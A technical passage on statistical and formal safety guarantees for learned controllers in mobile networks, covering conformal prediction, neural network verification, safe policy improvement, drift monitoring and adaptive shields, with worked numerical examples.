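
Online conformal prediction gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the quality of the predictions. Ordinary conformal prediction measures a predictor's errors on stored data and widens its uncertainty band accordingly, which works only if future data resemble the stored data. The online version adjusts the band after every decision, based on whether that decision turned out well.

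Zhang and colleagues add this to SafeOpt. Their program keeps a counter $c$ and updates it after each trial by

$$c \leftarrow c + \eta\,(v - a),$$

where $v$ is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise, $\eta$ is a step size, and $a$ is slightly below the tolerated violation rate. A higher counter means a larger caution factor $\beta$. When the counter reaches 1, $\beta$ becomes infinite, and only the settings known to be safe from the start remain.

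For 100 trials, a tolerated rate of 10%, a step size of 2 and a counter that starts at 0, their formula gives $a = 0.0859$. A violation adds 1.83 to the counter, and a safe trial subtracts 0.17. Since no violation can happen while the counter is at 1 or above, it never exceeds 2.83. After the last trial, the counter equals $2(V - 8.59)$, where $V$ is the number of violations, so there can be at most 10 violations.

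This argument doesn't rely on the Gaussian process, so it holds even if the kernel is wrong. In the simulation with the wrong kernel, the method stayed within tolerated violation rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. The bound does require exact feedback and a starting setting that remains safe, and a new building could make that setting unsafe. For noisy measurements, Zhang and colleagues count every reading below a small positive margin as a violation. The bound then holds with a chosen probability if the engineer can bound the noise.

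The limit applies to all the trials together and doesn't protect any individual trial. When the counter is at or below zero, $\beta$ is set to zero and the program uses the plain prediction. In the tilt example, the prediction after the first reading is positive at every tilt, so the antenna could go straight from 3° to 16°. Safe trials also lower the counter, which allows more violations later. After 50 safe trials in a row, the counter is at -8.6, and six violations can occur in a row before the program has to return to the starting setting.

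*Guaranteed Dynamic Scheduling of Ultra-Reliable Low-Latency Traffic via Conformal Prediction* (Cohen, Park and colleagues, 2023) applies the same principle to a base station. The base station divides each frame (a short block of transmission time) into slots and reserves some for urgent packets before it knows when they will arrive. A frame succeeds if every urgent packet gets a slot within the permitted delay. With a target success rate of 90%, each success lets the scheduler reserve slightly less, and each failure moves it nine times as far towards reserving more. If necessary, it can reserve every slot, which always works because the model allows at most one urgent packet per slot.

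The share of successful frames converges to the target however poor the traffic forecast is. A poor forecast only leaves fewer slots for other users. But a share above the target also falls back to it, so if an urgent service has a 90% target, 90% of its frames succeed in the long run, even where the network could have done better with little loss to other users.

*Conformal Lyapunov Optimization* (2025) extends this kind of constraint to decisions about power and transmission scheduling. It holds the reliability settings fixed within each frame, then adjusts them at the end using feedback from that frame.

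*Conformal Calibration* (Simeone, Park and Zecchin, 2025) recommends two stages for Open RAN programs. Before deployment, tests on stored data limit the probability of a violation under the conditions those data represent. During operation, online adjustment limits the average rate of violations over time, even if traffic shifts or two separately tested programs interfere with each other. An emergency service needs the first kind of limit, because a good yearly average doesn't help a caller whose connection fails.

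### inRAN and chance constraints

A chance constraint sets a minimum probability for meeting a target in the present situation. Zhao, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *inRAN*, apply one to a network slice, whose response time must stay below 500 milliseconds with a probability of at least 70%. The controller looks for the smallest number of resource blocks that satisfies

$$\Pr\{g(a \mid s) \le H\} \ge \epsilon,$$

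where $g$ is the response time for action $a$ in state $s$, $H$ is 500 milliseconds and $\epsilon$ is 0.7.

inRAN uses ten small neural networks instead of a Gaussian process. Software can convert these networks into readable formulas. Each network is trained on a different random sample of the data. The average of their predictions serves as the mean $\mu$ and the spread as the variance $\sigma^2$. After each round, inRAN retrains all ten on new data, with a penalty for changing weights that mattered for earlier data. It also shifts the threshold $H$ when the measured success rate differs from the target.

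The published condition is $\mu + \sigma^2\,\Phi^{-1}(\epsilon) \le H$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For a normal distribution, the $\sigma^2$ should be $\sigma$. With a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds and a probability of 80% (the 70% target plus the safety margin that Zhao and colleagues add), the correct amount to add to $\mu$ is 42 milliseconds. The published formula adds 2 milliseconds if times are measured in seconds, and 2,104 milliseconds if they are measured in milliseconds.

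Even with that corrected, disagreement between models doesn't measure variation in response time. With enough data, all ten networks may agree on a mean of 490 milliseconds. If individual response times vary around that mean with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, only 58% are below 500. Shifting the threshold can compensate for this, but only after the controller has missed its target. The printed rule also doesn't specify when to tighten the threshold and when to loosen it.

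Zhao and colleagues tested inRAN over the air with one base station and one device, after collecting 250 samples to train the first models. The table shows the share of control rounds in which the measured success rate exceeded 70%:

| Controller | 300 rounds | 2,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| inRAN | 92.67% | 95.80% |
| Lookup in earlier measurements | 77.33% | 85.50% |
| AdaSlicing (a Gaussian-process method) | 55.67% | 64.15% |

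inRAN needed about ten rounds to adapt to a change. It coped much better than the other two controllers, but it still missed the target in 22 of the first 300 rounds. Zhao and colleagues write that inRAN guarantees the constraint with a "92.67% assurance ratio", but this ratio is only the share of rounds that met the constraint in the test, and it sets no bound for later rounds. Each round also took an average of 25 seconds to compute on ordinary processors, too slow for an xApp's loop of at most one second. Most of that time went into retraining, and Zhao and colleagues expect graphics processors to cut the total to a few seconds.

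### From safe settings to a policy

Hammar and colleagues propose using a learned region as a guardrail for reinforcement learning. The policy may choose any setting inside the region, and a filter blocks the rest. This check is fast and stays in place when retraining changes the policy.

However, a policy that stays in the region may not meet the requirement with probability $\delta$. The program learned the region by holding each setting for a fixed period under the usual mix of traffic, while a policy chooses its settings according to the traffic. In the processor example, 0.6 cores meets the requirement 77% of the time, so a region with $\delta = 0.75$ includes it. A policy can stay in that region and use 0.6 cores only in busy periods, when it meets the requirement 30% of the time. With $\delta = 0.8$, the region excludes 0.6 cores, even for a policy that would use it only in quiet periods,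 when it meets the requirement 97% of the time.

The trials also didn't cover rapid switching between settings. Two handover thresholds may each be safe when the controller holds them for several readings, even though alternating between them every 15 seconds sends phones back and forth between cells.

Risk also builds up over a run when the limit applies to each decision separately. If each period has an independent 80% chance of success, ten periods all succeed only 11% of the time. To limit the risk of a whole run, an engineer has to either know how each action changes the next state, as in an MDP, or test the complete policy.

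## Certifying a trained policy and each update to it

A test of a complete policy covers only the situations that come up during the test. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 neural policies to steer a simulated agent past obstacles and selected the best five. None of the five hit anything in 100 random trials. A verifier, a program that looks for a proof or a counterexample, then found inputs for each policy that could lead it to steer into a wall. In a separate measurement, the five had collision rates between 0.21% and 0.62%. If those rates are per trial, even the worst policy had a better than even chance of completing 100 trials without a collision.

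A certificate covers every input in a stated set, including inputs that tests would miss. If the property concerns a single decision, the proof needs only the policy's weights, not a model of the radio network.

### Interval propagation

The simplest such proofs use interval propagation. Each input becomes a range, and a program computes a range that contains every possible output.

A typical neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results and a constant. It outputs the sum if that is positive, and zero otherwise. Suppose that one neuron in a tilt controller favours tilting down and computes

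$$\max(0,\ 2x_1 - 3x_2 + 0.5),$$

where $x_1$ is the congestion in the cell and $x_2$ the coverage shortfall, both on a scale from 0 to 1. An engineer wants to show that the neuron outputs zero whenever the shortfall is between 0.5 and 0.7 and congestion is between 0.2 and 0.4. The sum is highest when the input with the positive weight is at its upper end and the input with the negative weight is at its lower end:

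$$2 \times 0.4 - 3 \times 0.5 + 0.5 = -0.2.$$

The lowest sum is $2 \times 0.2 - 3 \times 0.7 + 0.5 = -1.2$. The whole range is negative, so the neuron outputs zero for all of these inputs.

For a whole neural network, the program repeats this layer by layer, using each layer's output ranges as the next layer's input ranges. The final range contains every possible output, but it can be much too wide. Suppose one neuron outputs $x_1 + x_2$, another outputs $x_1$, and the next layer subtracts the second from the first. The result is always $x_2$. If $x_1$ lies between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ between 0.2 and 0.4, the two neurons have ranges of 0.2 to 1.4 and 0 to 1, so interval propagation gives a difference between -0.8 and 1.4. A difference of -0.8 would require $x_1$ to be 0 and 1 at the same time, but the method treats the two ranges as independent.

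Splitting the input range reduces this error. If the program divides the range of $x_1$ into five equal pieces, each piece gives a difference between 0 and 0.6, which proves that the difference is never negative. With 50 pieces, the bounds tighten to 0.18 and 0.42. A failed proof doesn't mean that the policy misbehaves, since a finer split may still succeed. But each additional input multiplies the number of combinations to check, and splitting 30 inputs into five pieces each makes almost $10^{21}$ combinations.

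### Training towards a provable property

*C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) used interval propagation while training a controller for internet traffic, and *Canopy*, the current version of this work, does the same. The controller runs on the sending server, not in a base station. It sets the congestion window, the amount of data the server may have in transit before the receiver confirms its arrival. If the window is too large, data queue up along the way, and if it is too small, part of the connection's capacity goes unused.

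Yang and colleagues started from Orca, an existing learned controller. Orca's neural network multiplies the window proposed by TCP Cubic, a hand-written rule, by a factor between one quarter and four. In one test with low delays, TCP Cubic proposed a window above 100, but Orca repeatedly cut it to below 50 and left capacity unused.

Yang and colleagues defined two properties for the window:

- Performance: if all recent queueing delays are at least 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, the window must not grow. If they are all at most 0.25, it must not shrink.
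- Robustness: an error of up to 5% in the measured delay must not change the window by more than 1%.

A plain verifier only reports whether it found a proof, which gives a learner little to work with. C3 instead scores how close the policy is to a proof. At every training step, it computes the range of possible outputs and the share of that range that the property permits. If the window must not grow and its change could lie anywhere between -6 and 2, the score is $6/8 = 0.75$. The new reward is

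$$(1-\lambda)\,r + \lambda\, r_{\text{verifier}},$$

where $r$ is Orca's own reward and $r_{\text{verifier}}$ is this score. Yang and colleagues obtained their best model with $\lambda = 0.25$. The score has a blind spot, because it is zero whenever the whole range lies outside the permitted region. A policy that would enlarge the window by 1 or 2 scores no better than one that would enlarge it by 50 or 60.

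To measure the result, they split the range of delays into 50 pieces at each step of a test and counted how many pieces the verifier could prove. The table shows averages for different groups of tests:

| Part of the performance property | Pieces proved, Orca | Pieces proved, C3 | Steps with all 50 pieces proved, C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High delay: window must not grow | 24–44% | 54–69% | 50–66% |
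| Low delay: window must not shrink | 14–43% | 67–75% | 62–71% |

A separate model trained for robustness had full proofs at 44% to 70% of steps, while Orca had them at fewer than 5%.

These percentages cover only situations that occurred in the tests, not the policy's entire input space. Each proof lets the delay vary over a range but fixes throughput, packet loss and the other inputs at the values observed at that moment. Since a third or more of the steps typically lacked a full proof, no model has a certificate for the whole property.

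Measured performance also improved. In an emulated network with 22 bandwidth patterns, some recorded on commercial 4G networks, C3's 95th-percentile queueing delay was 7% to 38% lower than Orca's with small buffers and 29% to 78% lower with large ones. When Yang and colleagues added 5% noise to the delay readings, the robust model's bandwidth use fell by at most 2%, while Orca's fell by up to 18%. However, C3 used 7.5% less of the available bandwidth than Orca on links with large buffers and highly variable bandwidth. Training was also nearly five times slower.

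As Orca trained only on its own reward, the reward rose but the verifier's score fell. Further training can therefore improve a controller's average performance while making it harder to certify, so a certified controller needs another check after each update.

### From one decision to a whole run

Canopy's performance property concerns one decision at a time, so a sender that never changed its window would satisfy both parts, even if the queue stayed full forever.

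The same gap exists for antenna tilt. In the earlier example with four tilt settings, two low readings in a row violate the requirement. Suppose a verifier proves that a policy never tilts down after a low reading. The policy may still tilt down from 7° to 9° after a high reading. If the next reading is low, the policy can tilt back up to 7°, but the reading after that may also be low. The run then violates the requirement even though every decision has the proven property.

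Yang and colleagues explain that C3 doesn't support requirements on sequences of actions because checking them would require a model of how the network responds, and that such models generally need strong assumptions.

Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made an early attempt to prove properties of repeated decisions. Their previous tool, whiRL 1.0, searched for violations within a few steps of the start but couldn't rule them out in longer runs. whiRL 2.0 adds $k$-induction. To prove that a good event always happens eventually, the program looks for $k$ consecutive states without that event, starting from any state. If no such sequence exists, no run can go $k$ steps without the event. If one exists but doesn't begin at a real starting state, the program tries again with a larger $k$.

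They applied this to Aurora, a learned controller with 48 hidden neurons that sets the rate at which a server sends data. They proved that Aurora always raises its rate eventually while network conditions remain excellent. The proof succeeded for $k = 2$ within seconds, so at least one of any two consecutive decisions raises the rate. They also proved that Aurora eventually lowers its rate while conditions remain poor, but this proof needed $k = 5$ and took about 4.5 hours. A check of single decisions showed that Aurora can lower its rate even under excellent conditions.

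These proofs assume little more than that each decision's record of recent measurements overlaps with the previous decision's record. That is enough because both properties concern what the sender does. Proving a coverage requirement also depends on the probability that coverage fails at each antenna tilt, so that proof has to use a Markov decision process.

If an engineer has such an MDP, interval propagation can connect it to a neural policy. Each state of the MDP is a box of measurements, and the program computes the set $A_\pi(s)$ of actions that the policy might choose somewhere in box $s$. The risk of a violation within $h$ steps is then at most

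$$x_h(s) = \max_{a \in A_\pi(s)} \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,x_{h-1}(s').$$

This calculation covers only actions the policy might take, so a policy can pass even if a shield would have to restrict it. The result applies only to that policy.

### What new weights leave standing

Retraining a policy voids its certificate, but a shield's guarantee still holds if the shield's model is valid for every policy. The retrained policy needs a new proof even if it performs about as well as the old one. Amir and colleagues trained several copies of Aurora on the same data until they earned similar rewards, but the copies failed under different conditions. For some, failure depended on the ratio between the highest and lowest recent measurements, and for others it depended on the absolute values.

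In tests by Corsi and colleagues, the shield changed only 5% to 11% of actions, but running it at every step carried an overhead of 31 to 40 times. They therefore run it only on inputs where a verifier has not proved the policy safe. After retraining, those proofs no longer apply, so the shield has to run on every input until the verifier has checked the new weights.

Some proofs can be made to tolerate small updates. In the neuron example, suppose the first weight may lie anywhere between 1.9 and 2.1, and the second between -3.2 and -2.7. The highest possible sum is then

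$$2.1 \times 0.4 - 2.7 \times 0.5 + 0.5 = -0.01,$$

so the neuron still outputs zero. Any update that keeps both weights within these ranges, and leaves the constant at 0.5, needs no new proof. If retraining changes the second weight to -2.5, the update falls outside the range. The neuron then outputs 0.05 when congestion is 0.4 and the shortfall is 0.5, so the property is actually false.

*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) proposes verifying a whole network for ranges of weights, so that the proof still holds after any update that stays within those ranges. Wider ranges allow larger updates, but they also widen the computed range of outputs. If the weight ranges are too wide, the proof fails and no longer certifies even the original weights.

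The verifier has to run again after a larger update, but it can reuse part of its earlier work. Many verifiers split a difficult problem into two cases, according to whether a neuron's sum is positive or negative. In each case, the neuron follows a linear formula. The verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. With $n$ neurons there can be up to $2^n$ cases, so much of the effort goes into finding a small set of useful splits.

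Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, start verifying the updated network from the splits saved in the original proof. Their tool, IVAN, also removes splits that achieved little. It recalculates all the bounds with the new weights, so the result is a full proof for the updated network. In a small worked example, verifying from scratch takes nine bound calculations, simple reuse takes five, and IVAN takes three.

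On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as verification from scratch for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for networks that help aircraft avoid collisions. The largest speedup was 43 times. The method requires the old and new networks to have the same structure, and it works best when their behaviour is similar, for example after software rounds the weights to save memory. Retraining on months of new traffic could change a policy more, in which case IVAN would save less time.

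If the average speedup for image classifiers carried over to Aurora, the 4.5-hour proof would take a little under two hours. That would be fast enough for a controller that an operator retrains every night, but not for one that changes its weights every few minutes. Where many cells share one policy, as in KDDI's deployment, one proof could cover them all if its input ranges include the conditions in every cell.

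In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) reuse more detailed information, namely combinations of positive and negative neurons that cannot occur together. This made series of related checks up to 1.9 times as fast. The method can speed up repeating a proof on the same network for a narrower range of inputs, and it could speed up checking many properties of one version. The savings don't carry over to the next version, because new weights can make a previously impossible combination possible.

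### Improving on a baseline with its own records

A certificate can show that an updated policy avoids certain actions, but not that customers get better service than before. Safe policy improvement addresses service quality by using records from a trusted baseline policy and departing from that policy only where the records support the change. *Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning* applies SPIBB, one such method, to antenna tilt.

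SPIBB counts how often each action appears in the records for each state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy keeps the baseline's probability for that action. It gives the remaining probability to the best of the well-recorded actions. Suppose the threshold is 20, and the records from one state look like this:

| Action | Baseline probability | Records | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
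| Hold | 0.70 | 140 | 0 |
| Tilt down | 0.20 | 45 | 0.90 |
| Tilt up | 0.10 | 15 | 0.10 |

In the records, tilting down appears to give the highest long-term reward, so the new policy gives it all the probability that the baseline split between holding and tilting down. Tilting up keeps its 10% because 15 records are too few to judge it. The new policy copies the baseline if the threshold is extremely high, while a threshold of zero makes SPIBB an ordinary learner without protection.

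If a rule always takes the same action in a given state, its logs contain no records of the alternatives, so strict SPIBB could not change it. An operator who wants to improve such a rule from its logs needs some variation in the actions they record.

Vannella and colleagues tested their version in a static simulation with 21 cells. The baselines were a rule-based controller from a real network and a learner that they had stopped early. They collected up to 500 records from each baseline, trained new policies without further exploration, and repeated each experiment 20 times. The table shows the results with 100 records and a threshold of 100. All rewards are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

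| Policy | Average reward | Worst 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Partly trained learner | -0.327 | -0.448 |
| Improved from that learner | -0.278 | -0.399 |
| Rule-based controller | -0.219 | -0.309 |
| Improved from the rules | -0.151 | -0.224 |
| Best policy found | -0.141 | -0.211 |

The policy that started from the rules closed 87% of the gap between the rules and the best policy found. (The text gives this figure for a threshold of 10, but it matches the results for 100.) The improvement in the average is unlikely to be due to chance. The last column is weaker evidence, since the worst 5% of 20 runs is a single run. Even 50 records were enough to beat both baselines. However, the rule-based controller's results depended heavily on the threshold, especially in the worst cell.

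The published method also departs from SPIBB in a way that affects safety. The finished controller chooses actions by applying the softmax formula to its learned values, which gives every action some probability. The description includes no step that restores the baseline's probabilities for rarely recorded actions. With 100 records and a threshold of 100, nearly every action would count as rare, so strict SPIBB would copy the rules and improve nothing. The large gain therefore suggests that the tested policy was not subject to SPIBB's restriction.

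The formula for the count is also wrong as printed. Tilt and KPI values are continuous, so exact states rarely repeat, and Vannella and colleagues replace a simple count with a sum over all records of the same action. The printed formula adds up the distances to those records, so a situation far from all of them gets a higher count than a familiar one, when it should get a lower one. The experiments may have used a corrected formula.

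In either case, the improvement was measured in one simulator, and the study gives no numerical limit on the probability that a new policy is worse than its baseline. *Off-policy Learning for Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization* (2020) comes closer to an operator's situation because it uses records from a real 4G network for training and reports better results than the rules in use there. But it treats each tilt decision separately and ignores how one change affects later ones.

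### An error budget for endless updates

An operator can also test each new policy as a whole and accept it only if the data rule out an excessive risk. Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of a violation per run. As in the earlier example with 300 test days, a policy at or above this limit has at most a $0.99^n$ chance of completing $n$ independent runs without a violation. If the operator requires 299 runs without a violation, the chance of accepting such a policy is below 5%.

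Each further update is another chance to accept a bad policy by mistake. If the operator tests a new policy every week, and each one is just over the limit and has a 5% chance of passing, the chance of accepting at least one within a year is 93%.

One remedy is to set a total error for all updates and give each a share of it. For a total of 5%, update $k$ can receive

$$\delta_k = 0.05 \times \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}.$$

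The sum $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots$ equals $\pi^2/6$, so the shares add up to exactly 5% however many updates follow. The chance that any test wrongly accepts a bad policy is at most 5%, even if the tests' errors are related to one another. The required number of runs is

$$n_k = \frac{\ln(1/\delta_k)}{-\ln 0.99}.$$

| Update | Share of the error | Runs without a violation | Chance that a policy with a 0.1% risk passes |
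|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.04% | 348 | 71% |
| 2 | 0.76% | 486 | 61% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 806 | 45% |
| 52 | 0.0011% | 1,134 | 32% |
| 365 | 0.00002% | 1,522 | 22% |

The tenth update is allowed one hundredth of the first update's error probability, but certifying it takes only 2.3 times as many runs, because the number of runs grows with the logarithm of the inverse of that probability. The same ratio applies to tests based on Hoeffding's inequality, such as comparing average rewards with a baseline.

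This is still a lot of data to collect in live cells. If a run lasts one day, 806 runs take more than two years in one cell, or 39 days in 21 cells if the cells are independent.

Good policies can also fail these tests, as the last column shows. A policy whose true risk is a tenth of the limit would pass the first test 71% of the time, but the test for update 365 only 22% of the time. An engineer can reject good policies less often by using a longer test that allows a few violations, provided the rule is fixed before the test begins.

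Rejected candidates use up shares of the error too. If an engineer tests 20 versions and deploys the one that passes, that counts as 20 updates. Each test also needs new data, because a policy that has learned from the test runs of its predecessor may perform well on those runs and poorly on others. If the operator knows there will be only ten updates, equal shares of 0.5% require fewer runs overall, with 528 per test and 5,280 in total, compared with about 6,500 under the formula for endless updates.

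A proof about the policy's weights has no sampling error and uses none of this budget. An operator can therefore run the verifier first and use test runs only for candidates that pass. If the verifier finds that a candidate can take a forbidden action, the operator can reject it after using only computing time.

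## Detecting and handling changes in the network

A shield's guarantee can still hold after retraining, but not after a network change that makes the shield's model wrong. If the model puts an action's risk at 1% but the risk has risen to 5%, the shield keeps allowing the action and does not signal that the guarantee no longer holds.

### Changes with and without a date

The operator plans some changes itself, so it knows their dates and can withdraw the guarantee for the affected cells beforehand. A new cell adds interference to its neighbours and takes over some of their phones, so the neighbours' transition probabilities change on the day it is switched on. A software upgrade can change how a base station schedules traffic, or only how it compiles its measurements. If the new version leaves out phones that failed to connect, the share of measured points with enough signal rises although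 no customer is better off, and covHigh no longer means what it did when the engineer wrote the requirement.

Other changes are not scheduled, such as when traffic grows by a few percent a month, a building goes up, a counter fails, or another program starts to adjust the same cells. To detect these, the operator needs a monitor, a program that compares what happens in the network with what the shield's model predicts.

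### A sequential test for drift

Suppose the model predicts a violation after 1% of decisions, and the operator wants to know whether the rate has risen to 3%. A sequential test checks the evidence after every decision and stops once it is strong enough. The standard version, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, keeps a score that starts at zero. Each violation adds $\ln(0.03/0.01) = 1.099$, and each decision without a violation adds $\ln(0.97/0.99) = -0.0204$. For a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 1% chance of missing a change, the test signals a change when the score reaches $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$ and no change when it reaches $-4.6$.

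If the true rate is 3%, the score rises by an average of $0.03 \times 1.099 - 0.97 \times 0.0204 = 0.01316$ per decision. It ends at the upper limit in 99% of cases and at the lower one in 1%, so the average number of decisions is about

$$\frac{0.99 \times 4.595 - 0.01 \times 4.595}{0.01316} \approx 342.$$

At one decision every 15 minutes, this takes 3.6 days, and about 10 violations occur in the meantime. (The calculation ignores the small amount by which the last step overshoots the limit.)

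The same test detects a larger change sooner. At a true rate of 10%, it needs about 50 decisions, or half a day. But at any rate below 1.8% the score tends to fall, so the test will usually miss a rise from 1% to 1.5%, and slow traffic growth can go unnoticed for months. The monitor should keep comparing the network with the model's original prediction, because a comparison with last month's rate would show only one month's increase at a time.

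When nothing has changed, the test takes 488 decisions on average and then restarts. If a change occurs in the middle of a test, the score is already below zero, which can raise the average detection delay to about 500 decisions. The cumulative sum test avoids this extra delay by keeping the score at or above zero, but it produces false alarms more often.

This kind of monitor is too slow when the safety requirement is strict. An earlier example needed a risk of 0.0000035 per decision to keep the monthly risk at 1%. Detecting a threefold rise from that level again requires about ten violations, which would take 28 years to occur in one cell. In such cases, the monitor has to track more common events that the model also predicts. Under the recovery rule, a violation is two low readings in a row. If readings are independent, a rise in violations from 1% to 3% means low readings have risen from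 10% to 17.3%. A test on low readings detects this in about 180 decisions, roughly half as many as a test on violations needs.

Clustered violations can instead cause false alarms. Five violations in a row add 5.5 to the score, which is enough to trigger an alarm even if the score starts at zero. One stadium crowd could therefore set off the monitor although the long-run violation rate is still 1%. An engineer can reduce these false alarms by counting each crowd as one event, provided the model's prediction counts them the same way.

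### False alarms and many cells

A 1% error looks small until the monitor has run many times. One cell would have a false alarm about every 509 days, but 12,000 cells, the size of KDDI's deployment in February 2026, would have 24 a day. Stricter limits reduce this number and delay detection:

| Error each way | Average time to detect a rise to 3% | Violations before detection | False alarms in 12,000 cells |
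|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.6 days | 10 | 24 a day |
| 0.1% | 5.5 days | 16 | 3 every two days |
| 0.01% | 7.3 days | 21 | 1 every nine days |

Because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the error, a large operator should probably accept the extra days.

Pooling the cells speeds up the detection of shared changes. If a software upgrade raises the violation rate in all 21 cells of a district, together they produce 342 decisions in about four hours. But the pooled test can miss a local fault. If the rate rises to 3% in only one cell, the district average is 1.1%, which the test treats as no change. An operator therefore needs both a test per cell and a pooled one.

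### Falling back to a baseline

After an alarm, engineers can give control back to the baseline policy while they look for the cause, but this fails if the learned controller has left the network in a state that the baseline can't repair. In the earlier example with four tilt settings, an antenna at 9° may have two low readings in a row before any rule can bring it back to 3°.

Könighofer and colleagues describe the simplex architecture, a design from control engineering that switches earlier. It passes control to a verified base controller before the system leaves the region where that controller is known to work. If the base controller always tilts up, the learned controller could use 3° and 5° but not 7°, because at 7° a low reading would come too late for the base controller to guarantee a recovery.

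That region, however, comes from a model, and the alarm means the model may no longer be accurate. A new neighboring cell affects hand-written rules as well as learned ones. If the learned controller's violation rate has risen from 1% to 3% and the baseline's has risen to 5%, switching to the baseline makes service worse. As a precaution, the operator can keep the baseline running on a few comparable cells at all times to have a current measurement of its violation rate.

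A train can brake if its controller becomes unreliable, but a base station has no setting that is safe for every phone. Even keeping the current antenna tilt can lead to a violation. The fallback for a network is therefore another policy with its own risk, which the operator has to measure.

The network may also spend much longer on the fallback than the monitor needed to raise the alarm. In the earlier calculation, estimating a single transition probability to within two percentage points took 69 days of readings. If the baseline's normal violation rate is 1.5%, against 1% for the learned controller, 69 days on the baseline cause about 33 extra violations. Responding to a false alarm would then cause more than three times as many violations as the ten that a real change causes before detection. Engineers should therefore check for simple explanations, such as a public event or a broken counter,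 before rebuilding the model.

### Shields that adapt

An adaptive shield updates its model while the controller runs, which could shorten the time spent on the fallback. However, not all adaptive shields are designed for changing environments. Brorholt and colleagues adapt their shield as they learn more about an environment that they assume never changes. Their method counts every observation permanently, so outdated observations still distort the model after drift.

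Suppose a shield has 10,000 records of an action with a 1% violation rate, and the true rate then rises to 3%. After 1,000 more records, the estimate is 1.2%, and the 99% confidence interval from Hoeffding's inequality ends at 2.7%, below the true rate. If the shield used only the latest 1,000 records, the interval would include 3% but extend to about 8%, so the shield would block more actions.

More frequent updates don't necessarily help either. In the aircraft test, the final policy was unsafe in 12.9% of episodes when the program recomputed the shield every 250 episodes, and in 7.0% when it did so every 2,000. Another test showed the reverse, with 0% of episodes unsafe at the shorter interval and 8.2% at the longer one. Each new shield also changes which actions the learner can take, and in several tests rewards dropped after an update until the policy adjusted.

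Three other papers allow the environment to differ from what the engineer first assumed. None of them tests a mobile network.

| Work | What may change | What the proof gives | What the tests found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Unknown quantities in a model whose form is right | A limit on the probability of any unsafe state in a run | No crashes in four simulated tasks |
| Kwon and colleagues | Hidden physical quantities, such as friction | A limit on the average violation rate, if prediction errors stay calibrated | Few violations by simulated robots, also outside the training range |
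| Georgescu and colleagues | Logical assumptions about the surroundings | A repaired requirement that a controller can keep | Full compliance in a mine-pump task and an Atari game |

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest guarantee. In one example, a train has to stop before a fixed point, which takes a distance of $v^2/2b$ at speed $v$ with braking rate $b$. The shield lets the train accelerate only if full braking afterwards would still stop it before that point. The true braking rate is unknown, so the shield starts with a cautious lower bound and raises it as measurements come in. At 20 metres per second, raising the bound from 0.5 to 0.8 metres per second squared cuts the required distance from 400 to 250 metres.

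An engineer proves once, with symbols in place of numbers, that the shield is safe for any values within the bounds. While the train runs, the program only has to keep the bounds correct. Each new bound from noisy measurements has some chance of being wrong, and the program subtracts that chance from a fixed safety budget $\varepsilon$. When the budget runs out, the program stops updating the bounds. With probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, every state in the run is safe.

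The program must choose which measurements to combine without using their values, and it must not reuse a measurement in a later control cycle. Otherwise it could take ten readings and keep only the most favourable, which would make the stated error far too low.

In a simulated task of avoiding other aircraft, an unshielded learner crashed an average of 987 times during training and 25 times in the test afterwards. With the adaptive shield, it never crashed and earned almost the same reward, 6.6 instead of 6.7. A shield that kept its cautious initial bounds also prevented every crash, but the reward fell to 4.5. The adaptive shield increased the computing time for training by at most 15%.

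The proof assumes that the unknown quantities stay the same throughout a run. The program starts each run with cautious bounds and a new risk budget, and these budgets add up over runs. At $10^{-7}$ per run, as in most of the tests, the total risk over 10,000 runs is 0.1%. Within a run, a bound on a constant can only tighten, so it would become wrong if the brakes wore out halfway through.

Feng and colleagues treat quantities that vary with position differently, and an operator could apply their idea to drift over time. For a track of unknown slope, the engineer states how quickly the slope can change per metre, and an old measurement counts for less as the train moves away from it. For antenna tilt, suppose that the coverage margin can't fall by more than 0.1 percentage points a day. Nine independent readings on one day average 3 points, with normally distributed noise that has a standard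 deviation of 1 point. With an error of 0.1%, the true margin on that day is at least

$$3 - 3.09 \times \frac{1}{\sqrt 9} = 1.97 \text{ points.}$$

The bound falls by 0.1 points a day and reaches zero after 19.7 days, when the guarantee expires. The operator has to take new readings before then. But someone has to justify the limit of 0.1 points a day, and a new building or a power cut would exceed it at once. No formula describes radio coverage between buildings as dependably as physics describes a train's motion.

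In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) predict a robot's next state without such a formula. They use a weighted sum of the outputs of neural networks trained beforehand. As the robot moves, the program fits the weights to the robot's recent movements, so the predictions adjust to a change in friction or mass without retraining. The shield samples several actions from the policy, predicts the result of each, and subtracts a safety margin that online conformal prediction widens after large errors. It then picks from the actions that remain safe. If none do, it takes the action with the best score.

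Their theorem limits the average violation rate to $\delta + \bar\epsilon(1-\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the share of predictions whose error exceeds the margin and $\bar\epsilon$ accounts for steps at which the shield doesn't find a safe action. With $\delta = 2\%$, the limit is 2% if the shield always finds a safe action, but 11.8% if $\bar\epsilon$ is 0.1. The theorem gives only a range of 0 to 1 for $\bar\epsilon$, so it guarantees nothing until someone measures $\bar\epsilon$.

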